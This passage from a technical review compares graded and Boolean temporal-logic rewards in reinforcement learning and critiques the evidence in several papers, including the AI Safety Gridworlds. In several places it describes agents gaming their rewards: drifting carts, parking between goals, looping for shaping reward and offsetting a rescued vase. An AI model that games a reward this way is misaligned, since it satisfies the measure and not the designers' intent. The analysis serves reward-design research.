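In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a single link upright and hold it there. The graded atom "upright" rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the pendulum goes from hanging down to pointing up, and the graded "stabilised" is highest when the angular velocity is 0. The Boolean "upright" is true only if the cosine of the angle is exactly 1, and the Boolean "stabilised" only if the angular velocity is exactly 1, although a pendulum at rest has an angular velocity of 0. In a continuous environment, an agent almost never hits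 either value.

The Boolean agent therefore receives a penalty of 1 at every step, and since all Pendulum episodes have the same length, its actions can't affect its total reward. Its score of 45.03% is what one would expect from an agent that learned nothing. A pendulum that hangs motionless scores 50%, because it gets 0 for uprightness and 1 for stability. The 27-point gap therefore shows only that a graded reward is better than almost no reward. Boolean atoms with a tolerance, such as "within 10 degrees of upright", would have allowed a proper comparison.

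### What the completion score measures

The agents never receive the completion score, but the quantitative agents often train on the graded atoms used to compute it. In cart-pole, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker, the score is the average of two graded atoms, which in cart-pole are position and balance. In Mountain Car, it is the graded position itself. This favours the quantitative monitor, just as Li and colleagues favoured TLTL by plotting every agent's robustness. A success rate, like the one in the SPECTRL experiments, would be more neutral.

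An agent can also earn partial credit without completing the task. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb to a flag. The completion score rises from 0 at the left edge of the track (x = −1.2) to 1 at the flag (x = 0.5). A car parked at the bottom of the valley, at about x = −0.52, therefore scores 0.68 / 1.7 = 40%. The three agents scored between 37% and 42%, so few of their episodes can have ended at the flag. The 5-point lead of the agent trained with the quantitative monitor does not necessarily mean that it solved the task more often.

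The averages also cover every episode of training. In the grid environments, the share of random actions started at 100% and was multiplied by 0.9985 at each update. If the update came once per episode, the share averaged nearly a third over training and reached its 5% minimum only at the very end. Even an agent that had found the best policy would have lost points through random moves. The scores therefore reflect both how fast an agent learned and how good its final policy was.

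### Does the quantitative monitor always match or beat the Boolean one?

Adalat and Belardinelli write that the quantitative monitor "consistently matches or outperforms" the Boolean one. Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole, is an exception. The Boolean monitor scored 3.2 points higher there, with 95% confidence intervals of only ±0.10 points. The researchers also argue that the quantitative monitor should do at least as well as the Boolean one even when a graded specification is hard to write. Frozen Lake is a counterexample, since a graded specification is hard to write for that task and the quantitative monitor did worse.

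This doesn't count against grading, because neither monitor in Frozen Lake gives graded rewards. Both use the same formulas, weights and Boolean atoms, so they should give the same reward at every step. The gap must come from chance or from some other difference, such as what the agent can observe of the monitor's state. The intervals may understate the role of chance. They are about as narrow as they would be if all one million episodes were independent, but the 2,000 episodes in each run share one learner.

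Frozen Lake is an accidental control because its two monitors should be identical, yet their results differ by 3.2 points. A lead of 1 or 2 points elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that grading helps. Cart-pole's 2.4-point difference is also smaller than Frozen Lake's, although the comparison is rough because the learning algorithms differ.

Adalat and Belardinelli also report how many episodes the agents took to converge. They count a run as converged once its average reward has barely changed over five intervals in a row. For the continuous environments, they give no convergence figures for the quantitative monitor. They give figures for the Boolean monitor in three of these environments (Acrobot, Mountain Car and Pendulum), and each time the agent had settled on a worse policy. The table gives the figures for the grid environments.

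| Environment | Boolean, episodes | Quantitative, episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 45 | 29 |
| Cliff Walking | 25 | 2.3 |
| Taxi | 1,301 | 1,221 |
| Island Navigation | 71 | 144 |
| Sokoban | 71 | 103 |
| Conveyor Belt | 468 | 518 |

The quantitative monitor was faster only in the first three environments, where its atoms are Boolean. It was slower in both environments with graded atoms, Sokoban and Conveyor Belt. These figures therefore don't support the claim that grading shortens training.

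The figures may not be reliable. Each interval in Adalat and Belardinelli's test is 32 episodes long, so no run can pass it before episode 160. Eight of the 12 numbers in the table are below 160, including the 2.3 for Cliff Walking.

### The three safety gridworlds

Island Navigation, Sokoban and Conveyor Belt come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small grid environments that DeepMind built to expose unsafe behaviour. Each environment has a visible reward and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. In these three environments, the quantitative monitor led the Boolean one by 1.6 points or less. Adding the monitors also changes what the environments test.

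Island Navigation tests safe exploration by having a robot reach a goal on an island without entering the water, which would break it. Leike and colleagues wanted the robot to stay dry during training as well as afterwards, so they gave it its distance from the water. Both standard algorithms they tried learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning.

Adalat and Belardinelli's agents explored by taking random actions, and Leike and colleagues point out that this kind of exploration cannot guarantee safety. A monitor can punish an agent for entering the water only after the agent has entered it. The completion score is 0 if the agent enters the water and otherwise depends on its distance from the goal, so it doesn't show how often the agent entered the water.

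In Island Navigation, agents trained with either monitor scored about 20 points lower than agents trained with the environment's own reward. The environment's reward doesn't penalize entering the water, because DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the suite's released code, applies the 50-point penalty only to the hidden score. One likely reason for the difference is that the monitors give 100 for every dry step and only 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The atoms are Boolean in both arms, so the result doesn't show the effect of grading.

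Conveyor Belt joined the suite in 2018. A vase moves along a belt and breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for pushing it off in time. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, designed it to expose a flaw in certain penalties for side effects. These penalties compare the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an agent that rescues it continually incurs the penalty. The agent can avoid this by earning the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

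Neither of Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors includes a penalty of this kind, so neither gives the agent this reason to put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with no penalty already scored 0.98 out of 1. In Adalat and Belardinelli's experiments, the agent scored 61% with the environment's own reward and below 30% with the monitors. Part of the difference probably comes from measurement, since Krakovna and colleagues trained for 10,000 episodes and phased out random actions completely, while Adalat and Belardinelli averaged over 2,000 episodes with many random actions. The monitors' low scores are therefore mainly evidence of slow learning, not of offsetting.

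Sokoban tests whether an agent avoids side effects that nobody has told it about. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. In Leike and colleagues' version, the visible reward doesn't depend on the box's position, but the hidden performance function subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall it cannot be moved away from, and 10 if in a corner.

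Both monitors give a reward of 100 for "always keep the box away from walls". The graded atom for this requirement gives a penalty of 0.5 when the box is against one wall and 1 when it is in a corner, the same proportions as in the hidden performance function. Leike and colleagues warn that training an agent by "peeking at" the performance function would not be progress, because the aim is to find methods that avoid side effects in general. An agent that learns from these monitors to protect the box has learned to follow an explicit instruction.

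Sokoban is nevertheless the gridworld where grading has the clearest advantage in principle. Adalat and Belardinelli note that the agent has to move the box to a less than ideal position to get past it. The Boolean atom has the same value whether the box touches one wall or sits in a corner, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the safer position. Under the safety rule, touching even one wall would also cancel the reward for reaching the goal. The graded atom scores one wall 0.5 and a corner 0, which favours the safer position. Even so, the quantitative monitor led by only 1.15 points. A designer could also make this distinction with two Boolean atoms, one for walls and one for corners.

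## Does grading help once progress through an automaton is already rewarded?

Grading helped in grid worlds. Agents rewarded for getting closer to the next region learned faster than agents rewarded only for completing steps of an automaton, and on one long task they were the only ones that learned anything. The experiments in continuous environments do not settle the question. CyclER, the method whose experiments come closest to settling it, used grading in two of its three domains but not in the third.

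Rewarding progress through the automaton can speed up learning substantially without grading. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested this on a task with three subtasks in sequence. The agent converged in 75 episodes with the extra reward, whereas without it the average satisfaction probability was only 5.67% at that point, though it eventually reached a similar level. The SPECTRL experiments did not separate the effect of rewarding progress from that of the closeness score.

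### Scoring part of a run

In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) proposed an early alternative, without an automaton, to one robustness score per episode. They objected that a single score influences every state in the episode equally, whether or not the agent acted well there, so they divided the run into windows. For a formula "always φ", each step receives the robustness of φ measured from that step to the end of its window, which they called bounded horizon nominal robustness (BHNR).

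One experiment tested BHNR on cart-pole with windows of 15 steps. The standard reward was 1 for each step with the pole within 12° of upright and the cart within 2 units of the center, and −10 otherwise. The formula used for BHNR was stricter, with limits of 2° and 0.5 units, and it also required the cart to keep slowing to almost zero speed. Early in training, the agent trained on the formula kept the pole up for longer. The standard reward is close to a Boolean one but expresses a looser requirement, so the comparison changes both the task description and the grading.

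Balakrishnan and Deshmukh included the speed condition because agents trained on the standard reward tend to let the cart drift slowly until the episode ends, which they describe as reward hacking. Their plots show only reward and episode length, so we can't tell from them whether the new formula stopped the drift.

In a second experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to fly to a random point. The BHNR agent reached a higher normalised reward than an agent trained on a hand-tuned reward, but the two rewards measure different things, so this doesn't show that it flew better.

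### How CyclER rewards a task that never ends

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints*, studied tasks with no final step, such as "keep visiting the red, yellow and green regions forever, and never enter the blue one". Such a task uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. In this example, the automaton returns to its accepting state each time the agent completes a round of the three regions.

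The plain Boolean reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state. The discount applies once per visit instead of once per time step, so a slow round earns as much as a fast one. The agent still has to complete a whole round by luck before it earns anything. Shah and colleagues made this harder by adding a second reward unrelated to the formula, such as a bonus for entering purple regions. An agent that finds these bonuses first may never learn the task.

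CyclER, short for "cycle experience replay", gives partial credit for each round:

1. Before training, it lists the automaton's minimal accepting cycles, which are routes from an accepting state back to itself with no smaller loop inside them. It also lists the paths that lead from the start to an accepting state.
2. After each trajectory, it works out what the agent would have earned on every path and cycle. On a cycle with n transitions, each new transition earns 1/n.
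3. It trains the agent with the rewards from the cycle on which the trajectory advanced furthest.

The choice in step 3 matters because some cycles are physically impossible. The automaton for the three regions includes a shortcut that requires being in yellow and green at the same time, but those regions don't overlap. No trajectory can take that shortcut, so CyclER uses a different cycle.

CyclER also records which transitions it has already rewarded and clears the record at each accepting state. Suppose an accepting cycle runs through states 3, 1 and 2, and a side loop runs through 1, 2 and 0. Both include the move from 1 to 2. Without the record, an agent could repeat the side loop forever, collecting reward for that move each time and never reaching the accepting state 3.

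The graded variant replaces the fixed 1/n with a reward for progress towards the next transition:

reward = (score at the new state − score at the old state) / (n × (highest score − lowest score)).

The score here is the quantitative value of the next transition's condition. Suppose it is minus the distance to the next region, the largest possible distance is 10, and the cycle has four transitions. Moving from 6 units away to 5 then earns 1/40, or 0.025, and moving back loses it again. The whole approach from 6 to 0 earns 0.15, whatever route the agent takes. (As printed, the formula pays only on the step that completes a transition, but the paper's worked example pays for every step of the approach.)

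The journal version, *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), claims that its policies satisfy the formula with near-optimal probability. The 2024 proof of this claim assumes that each completed cycle earns a total reward of 1, which is true only without grading. With grading, the total depends on how far apart the cycle's regions are.

Suppose a robot can alternate between A and B, which are 2 units apart, or between C and D, which are 8 apart. With a largest distance of 10, a round trip earns 4/20 = 0.2 in the first case and 16/20 = 0.8 in the second. If the robot can always keep up the A–B loop but manages the C–D loop only half the time, and earns nothing when it fails, it averages 0.2 per round on the first loop and 0.4 on the second. The graded reward then favours the less reliable policy, because it grades successes as well as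 failures.

### Why one score for the whole run fails on these tasks

Shah and colleagues give two reasons for not using ordinary robustness here. First, robustness gives one number for a whole trajectory, which makes credit assignment hard. A training episode in one of their domains lasts 700 steps, and the learner can't tell from a single number at the end which actions helped. Second, the number often has little to do with visits to accepting states. In the task with three colored regions, the score is about the same whether the agent completes one round, two or three.

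The minimum and maximum rules explain the second problem. "Always eventually A" requires a visit to A at or after every step, including the last one, so its score on a finite run is A's score at the last step. In a task with four zones to visit forever, the formula's score is the smallest of four such scores, which is minus the distance to the farthest zone when the episode ends. An agent can maximise this by stopping at a central point between the zones without visiting any of them.

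A Boolean reward calculated in the same way would be no better. It would require the agent to be in all four zones at once on the last step, so every trajectory would earn 0. Applying a formula about an endless run to a finite one causes this problem for both quantitative and Boolean semantics.

### What the CyclER experiments compared

The experiments used three continuous domains. In FlatWorld, a point moves around a plane with colored regions and purple bonus areas. In ZonesEnv, a simulated robot with distance sensors has to keep visiting four zones, and hazard areas carry a small penalty. In ButtonsEnv, the robot has to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. Shah and colleagues trained all agents with PPO, using five random seeds, then tested the best policies from training over longer episodes, averaging 50 runs. The table shows the mean number of visits to an accepting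 state.

| Task reward | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER without grading | 2.0 | not tested | not tested |
| CyclER with grading | not tested | repeated visits | repeated visits |
| Boolean, accepting states only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, without the second reward | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| TLTL robustness | not tested | 0 | 0 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding progress through the automaton can be enough without grading. Shah and colleagues also ran a simpler FlatWorld task with two regions to visit and no second reward. The Boolean agent learned it consistently, but the CyclER agent learned it faster and completed more rounds. Neither agent used grading, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of rewarding progress.

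The results from the other two domains don't show what grading adds, because no agent there was rewarded only for progress through the automaton. Shah and colleagues used grading there because the dynamics were more complex, which is reasonable, but CyclER might have worked without it. They claim that quantitative semantics improved performance, but they base this on comparing graded CyclER with TLTL and BHNR, which also use quantitative semantics.

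The zeros for TLTL and BHNR do show that grading alone is not enough. The parking problem is probably enough to explain the result for TLTL. In ButtonsEnv, TLTL's score doesn't even depend on the obstacles. The score for avoiding them is never below 0 and the scores for the buttons are never above 0, so the minimum always comes from a button. BHNR scores each step separately, which gives the agent some reason to visit every zone. But its windows were as long as the training episodes, and the minimum still did not reflect progress on any zone except the worst.

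### Distance as a potential

*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on grading. A symbolic automaton has numerical conditions on its transitions, such as "x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 4", so one can measure how far the agent is from meeting them.

The basic reward is Boolean and undiscounted. The agent receives a fixed amount, d_max, when it first reaches an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

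To this, Balakrishnan and colleagues add a potential Φ that estimates the distance left to travel. It is the distance from the agent to the next region plus the distances between the regions that follow, along whichever branch of the automaton looks shortest. The shaped reward is

R̂ = R − (Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)).

If the agent is 20 units from A, A is 20 from B, and B is 20 from C, then Φ is 60. A step towards A lowers Φ to 59 and gives a reward of 1, while a step away gives a reward of −1.

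The experiments compared four rewards using tabular Q-learning on grids, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways at each move. The four were the basic Boolean reward, a reward with an earlier method's potential based only on the number of automaton steps left, the paper's own distance potential, and the robustness reward of Aksaray and colleagues. Each result combines five training runs, with 100 test episodes at each checkpoint.

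- **Reaching a corner of a 6 × 6 grid in time.** The distance potential was the fastest to reach a satisfaction probability of 1. The robustness reward came second but was unstable. The step potential did exactly as well as the Boolean reward, since the task has only one useful step and the potential doesn't change until the agent completes it.
- **Visiting two cells within five steps of each other, repeatedly, on a 4 × 4 grid.** The step potential did poorly because it drew the agent towards local maxima. The robustness reward also did poorly once a longer time horizon multiplied the histories in the agent's state.
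- **Visiting regions A, B and C in order on a 25 × 25 grid.** Agents with the Boolean reward or the step potential learned nothing useful in 50,000 training iterations. The agent with the distance potential found successful trajectories fairly quickly.
- **Reaching D through either A and B or C alone, on a 16 × 16 grid with walls.** The distance potential did much better than the step potential. The Boolean reward also did well.

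The task with three regions answers the question most directly, because the agents with the step and distance potentials shared the same automaton, basic reward and learning algorithm and differed only in the potential. Region A covered 9 of the grid's 625 cells, so an agent exploring at random rarely reached it, and credit for reaching it was of little use.

In the task with two branches, rewarding automaton steps hurt more than it helped. The step potential favoured the route through C because that route has fewer automaton steps, even though the walls made it a poor choice. The Boolean reward did not have this bias. The distance potential also ignores walls, but it misled the agent less.

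These results don't completely isolate the effect of grading, because the distance potential includes the length of the whole remaining route, whereas an atom's score covers only the next region. The comparison did not include an agent with step credit plus the distance to the next region, which is roughly what graded CyclER provides.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also state that their shaping preserves the optimal policies, citing Ng and colleagues. Every successful run earns the same total, because Φ is 0 in accepting states. But the definition doesn't set Φ to 0 when an episode runs out of time, so a failed run loses reward according to the distance it had left.

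Suppose d_max is 24, and leave out the starting potential, which is the same for both policies. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and stops 60 units short when it fails averages 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 60 = 15.6. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time and stops 2 units short when it fails averages 0.85 × 24 − 0.15 × 2 = 20.1, so the less reliable policy earns more shaped reward. Setting Φ to 0 at the end of every episode would fix this.

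### Reward machines that measure distance

*Numeric Reward Machines* runs a similar test with agents that visit objects in order on a grid. The machines differ only in their rewards. They all move to their next state when the agent reaches the right object, so the transitions stay Boolean.

| Machine | Reward on the way | Reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | automatic shaping based on the machine's states | R |
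| Numeric–Boolean | r for each step that reduces the distance | R |
| Numeric | minus the distance, at every step | 0 |

The researchers trained agents with ordinary Q-learning, with counterfactual experiences and with the hierarchical options method. Agents learned significantly faster with either of the machines that used distance than with the Boolean one. This supports the results with symbolic automata, but the grid had no obstacles apart from its outer walls, so getting closer was always the right move. Adalat and Belardinelli had found that distance was a poor guide on small grids with obstacles.

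Neither distance reward is potential-based, so each can change which policy is best. The paper analyses this for the numeric–Boolean machine on a map with two suitable targets in opposite corners, where every move brings the agent closer to one of them. The agent then earns r at every step and could do so forever, which is worth r/(1 − γ) in total. Going straight to a target is the better choice only if this is less than R, or

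r < R(1 − γ).

If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, r has to be below 0.1. If r were 0.2, walking back and forth forever would be worth 2, twice the reward for arriving. With a single target, the agent can earn r only on every second step, but walking back and forth is still worth more than arriving if r is above about 0.21. CyclER's graded reward avoids this problem by subtracting reward for steps in the wrong direction.

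The numeric machine has a different weakness on tasks with several steps. When the agent reaches the first object, the machine starts measuring the distance to the second, so the penalty suddenly grows. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent stands next to the first object, and the second is 10 steps beyond it. The discounted penalties total 31.4 if the agent collects the first object and walks to the second, but only 15.3 if it steps back and forth near the first object forever. The paper's analysis of shortest paths covers a single subtask, where this cannot happen.

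Levina and colleagues later limited numeric machines to variables with finitely many values. A continuous distance would require infinitely many states in the equivalent Boolean machine, so the approach doesn't directly apply to a robot with a continuous position.

### Robustness as a trigger

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* presents RM-STL, a method whose rewards are fixed amounts attached to the transitions of a reward machine. Robustness triggers transitions, for example when the lowest value that a formula's robustness could still take rises above a threshold. The agent can also observe the robustness of short formulas over a sliding window. Bozkurt and colleagues likewise use robustness without making it the reward, which they derive from acceptance by an automaton.

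The researchers chose short formulas because the robustness of a long one gives little information until the episode is nearly over. They leave using STL for reward shaping to future work.

In the first experiment, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door on grids of increasing size. The baseline was PPO with the environment's own reward, which the agent receives only for opening the door. The researchers trained five agents with each method. The published averages are consistent with one test episode per agent and a score of 0 for each failure. If so, they imply the following numbers of successes.

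| Grid size | RM-STL, successes out of 5 | Plain PPO, successes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 11 | 5 | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 |

The reward machine clearly helped on the largest grids, though five episodes per cell give only a rough success rate. Grading did not contribute, because "has the key" and "the door is open" are either true or false. The improvement must come from the machine's memory, its rewards or both.

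The second experiment used cart-pole. The cart had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there with the pole upright. The agent earned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents settled near A and collected 2 per step for the rest of the episode, for a total of around 800.

To prevent this, the researchers added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten training runs reached a total of around 3,000, so the cart completed the task. The rule can't take effect before step 400 of a 500-step episode, so an agent stuck at A loses at most the last fifth of its episode. The experiment isolates the effect of the stopping rule, which is Boolean and corrects a problem that the step rewards created.

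In the third experiment, a simulated car had to drive fast, avoid collisions and prefer the right-hand lane. The researchers varied the rewards and penalties, and the car's behaviour changed accordingly, but they did not compare the method with any other. None of the three experiments tested the same reward machine without robustness.

### When denser rewards stop helping

The value of grading may also depend on how good the agent already is. *AtomicRL* (2026) studied this in robot manipulation, without temporal logic. It started from a policy trained on a few demonstrations and compared rewards for completed subtasks with denser rewards for progress within them. With SAPO, one of the two learning algorithms it used, the subtask rewards led to a higher success rate.

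Dense rewards sped up learning while the success rate was low. They became less useful later, and the researchers suggest this was because they diluted the reward for finishing and drew the policy towards small local gains. The researchers therefore reduced the weight of the dense reward gradually during training. This fits the grid-world results, where distance helped most when agents learned from scratch and could not complete even the first subtask by chance.

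## Can agents learn these tasks without a robustness reward?

In simulation, agents have learned tasks with deadlines, parking manoeuvres with several stages and errands with many parts without being rewarded for the formula's robustness. They usually did better than agents trained on robustness when researchers compared the two. But several of these training methods still use graded scores, either in the reward or in preparing it, and the compared agents often differ in memory as well as reward.

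### Reward machines with clocks

Bozkurt and colleagues extended reward machines to signal temporal logic by adding clocks to track its time limits. Take the formula "eventually reach the target region, and from then on, return within 1 second whenever you leave it". The machine tracks it as follows:

1. The agent chooses when to commit, meaning that the rule about returning applies from that moment on.
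2. At every step the robot spends outside the region, the machine splits into two copies. One goes on watching the robot, and the other starts a clock.
3. If the robot returns before the clock passes 1 second, the copy with that clock accepts permanently. If not, it rejects permanently.

The run satisfies the formula only if no copy rejects. The agent observes a list of the copies and their clocks, so its policy can depend on which deadlines are running. The list has a fixed length (50 entries in the experiments), and once it is full, the machine treats any new copy as rejected.

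The reward depends on acceptance and isn't sparse, even though every test behind it is Boolean. The machine starts with a share of 1 and divides it equally among the resulting copies whenever it splits. The reward at each step is a small amount r multiplied by the total share of the accepting copies. With r at 0.1, a committed robot inside the region receives 0.1 per step. The reward falls to 0.05 on its first step outside and 0.025 on its second, then goes back to 0.1 if the robot returns in time. If the first clock runs out, the robot loses half the share and can never again receive more than 0.05 per step.

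Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A policy can also satisfy the formula with a lower return, as when a robot leaves the region and returns in time. In their experiments, the agent starts each task with a sequence of visits still to make and misses some reward at the beginning. No policy can therefore reach 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these tasks.

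### The objections to robustness

Their main objection to a robustness reward is the memory it needs, which increases when tasks have deadlines. For example, a robot might have to return to a central area within 30 steps of every visit to a target. A Boolean monitor for this rule needs only one timer, for the oldest visit that the robot has not yet followed with a return. Robustness also depends on how far the robot went into the target at each recent step and how close it has come to the center since, so a robustness monitor may have to store up to 30 pairs of numbers. Longer or nested deadlines require even more memory.

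They also object that maximising average robustness can favour a policy like the risky one discussed earlier, so they aim to maximise the probability of satisfaction instead. They use robustness only to evaluate the trained agents and to reward the baseline agents.

### Results against robustness rewards

The experiments used five simulated environments: cart-pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. Each task was defined on a single number x, such as the horizontal position of the cart or fingertip. The partial task was to reach x > 3, then x < −3, while always keeping x between −6 and 6. The full task also required the agent to bring x back between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The researchers removed the environments' own rewards, so the cart-pole agent did not have to balance its pole.

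The baselines received the robustness score at every training step. Some took the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x as input, and one used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. All agents trained with PPO for 400,000 steps, with five random seeds.

| | Reward machine | Robustness baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Partial task | satisfaction rate quickly reached 1 | lower, except in one robot-arm environment (Fetch), where they were competitive |
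| Full task | satisfaction rate at or near 1 | much worse than on the partial task |

Agents trained with the reward machine also generally reached higher robustness than the baselines, even though only the baselines were trained on robustness directly. The published curves make every method look somewhat better than it was, because the researchers smoothed them with a filter that keeps the highest recent value. They report the length of training only in environment steps, so we don't know how much computing time the list of clocks adds.

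In these results, the complete method works better on tasks with deadlines, but they don't establish that the reward is the reason, because no agent combined the machine's memory with a robustness reward. An agent that sees 500 past values has all the information it needs, but it must work out for itself which deadlines are running.

The way episodes ended may also have hurt the baselines. Bozkurt and colleagues turned off the environments' usual reasons for stopping early, except for safety violations. An agent that stays at x = 0 has a robustness of −3 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there for 500 steps gives a return of about −298, while ending the episode after 20 steps by leaving the safe interval would give about −55. Completing the task is better than either, but an agent that hasn't learned to do that may learn to end the episode instead.

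### The same machine with and without grading

The researchers also tested two versions of their machine, and this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of grading. The Boolean version makes each transition as soon as x crosses a threshold. The graded version treats x as a noisy measurement, so near a threshold only part of the share makes the transition.

In the experiments, credit for entering a final target starts at 0 on the boundary and rises to full one unit inside. The penalty for danger starts one unit before the unsafe region and reaches full strength at its edge. If the target begins at 3 and the danger begins at 6, the agent gets full credit only between 4 and 5, whereas the Boolean version gives full credit anywhere between 3 and 6.

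This grades only successes. An agent at 2.9 gets no more credit for the target than one at 0 in either version. Consistent with this, satisfaction rates were generally similar, while the graded version usually produced higher robustness. Grading therefore gave the agents wider safety margins but did little to help them learn the task. The comparison is imperfect because the agent also observes the shares, which carry more information in the graded version.

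### Spatiotemporal tubes

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* replaces the formula with a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. The tube must be chosen so that any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. If a robot must be in one room from 15 to 20 seconds and in another at some point between 33 and 35 seconds, the tube lies inside the first room throughout the first period and inside the second room at some moment in the later one. The agent only needs to know its current state and the time, so it doesn't have to remember where it has been.

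For a ball-shaped tube, the reward at each step is

k × (radius of the tube − distance from its center),

where k is a positive constant. With k and the radius both at 1, a robot 0.3 from the center earns 0.7, and one 1.5 from the center loses 0.5. This is a graded reward, though it is simpler than robustness because it depends only on the present moment. It grades failures by how far the robot is outside the tube and successes by how close it is to the center.

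For a box-shaped tube, the reward is the sum of the margins in each dimension. This sum can be positive outside the tube, although the paper states that the reward penalises any departure from it. If a cart is 0.1 outside its position limits while its pole is 0.2 inside its angle limits, the total with equal weights is +0.1. Using the minimum margin instead would give −0.1.

Robustness is still used, but before training, to construct the tubes. In *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025) write the center and radius of ball-shaped tubes as polynomials in time, then search for coefficients that keep the robustness positive at many sample points. Robustness can change only by a limited amount between neighbouring samples, so a large enough margin at the samples keeps it positive between them too. *Approximation-free Control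 for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Spatiotemporal Tubes* (2025) uses a similar method for box-shaped tubes.

In principle, tubes cover every STL formula with a finite time limit. But a tube commits the agent to one way of satisfying the formula. In one task, a spacecraft had to pass through either of two regions on the way to its goal. The tube goes through one, and the agent can't switch if the other turns out to be easier. The search for a ball-shaped tube also doesn't model the robot, so the robot may not be able to follow the tube.

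The researchers trained agents on three tasks:

| System | Task | Time to build tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds, reach another by 35 seconds, avoid two obstacles | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Cart-pole | swing the pole up within 5 seconds, then visit two places on schedule while balancing it | 25 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Spacecraft | pass through one of two regions, then reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle | 0.91 seconds | 15 minutes |

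The paper reports that the agents satisfied all three formulas, although the cart briefly left its tube. The spacecraft agent also stayed within a limit on its control input that an earlier tube controller had exceeded. However, the researchers compared their reward with robustness-based methods only in a table of features, such as whether a method needs to store past states. They didn't train any agents with a robustness reward or report satisfaction rates, so the experiments show that tube rewards can work but don't establish whether they work better than robustness rewards.

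### Learning from relabelled failures

Hindsight experience replay (HER) keeps the reward Boolean and changes the data the agent learns from. Suppose a car tries to reach the point (0.2, 0.08) but stops at (0.1, 0.05). The agent stores the failed drive, then stores a copy with (0.1, 0.05) as the goal, so the copy counts as a success. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, the neural network can apply what it learned about one goal to others nearby, so distance affects learning even though the reward doesn't measure it.

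Relabelling requires goals that the program can change, but an atom called "at the goal" has no number to replace. *Do It for HER* uses a first-order temporal logic, in which an atom can be an inequality such as (x − a)² + (y − b)² < 0.03². The user lists the constants that the program may change, here a and b. The program then translates the formula into an automaton.

The paper combines relabelling with the counterfactual experiences that some of DiRL's competitors used. If the car never finds its first checkpoint, relabelling alone teaches it only how to reach places before the checkpoint. With counterfactual copies, the car can also learn from the same drive how to reach places after the checkpoint.

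The experiments tested DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, with and without each technique, using 20 runs per method. In four parking tasks, a car had to pass one or two checkpoints and then reach a point or park in a particular space at the right angle.

- **Neither technique.** The agent struggled on most tasks and failed completely on the harder ones.
- **Counterfactual experiences only.** The agent coped well with larger automata but fell behind when the final goal was hard to find.
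- **Relabelling only.** The results were mixed, with the clearest gains where finding the goal was the main difficulty.
- **Both techniques.** The agent was the best or close to the best on every task. It was the only one to learn the hardest, which had two checkpoints and a parking space.

The differences were smaller on three tasks with a simulated arm. No method was always best, but the combination learned faster on two of the tasks. The hardest parking task also required more data in each training update.

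These results show that a Boolean reward can be enough even for tasks that an ordinary agent fails to learn with that reward. No agent trained on robustness, so the results don't show which approach is faster. None of the seven tasks included anything to avoid. Moving the goal can turn a missed target into a success, but it gives the agent no measure of how close it came to a wall.

### Many subtasks in any order

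Some long tasks are hard for reasons largely unrelated to sparse rewards. If a robot has to collect eight boxes in any of the 40,320 possible orders, a Boolean reward machine needs a state for each of the 2⁸ = 256 sets of boxes the robot might have collected. A robustness reward wouldn't avoid this, because the agent would still need to know which boxes remain.

Levina and colleagues train one policy per subtask, so a delivery task with eight boxes needs eight policies for collecting them. To choose the next box, the agent estimates how many steps the whole task will take after each possible choice. Although the task gives a reward only for finishing, their method found optimal policies with both two and eight boxes. DiRL found a suboptimal policy with two boxes and failed with eight, while ordinary Boolean machines ran out of memory with more than five.

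More frequent rewards can make the result worse. In a game about touching moving balls, one variant of the method gave the agent a reward of 1 for every completed subtask, however long the whole episode took. The agent settled on worse policies because the quickest way to touch one ball can leave it badly placed for the next. The full method reduces the reward for finishing a subtask quickly if doing so makes the whole episode longer.

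### The case for keeping robustness

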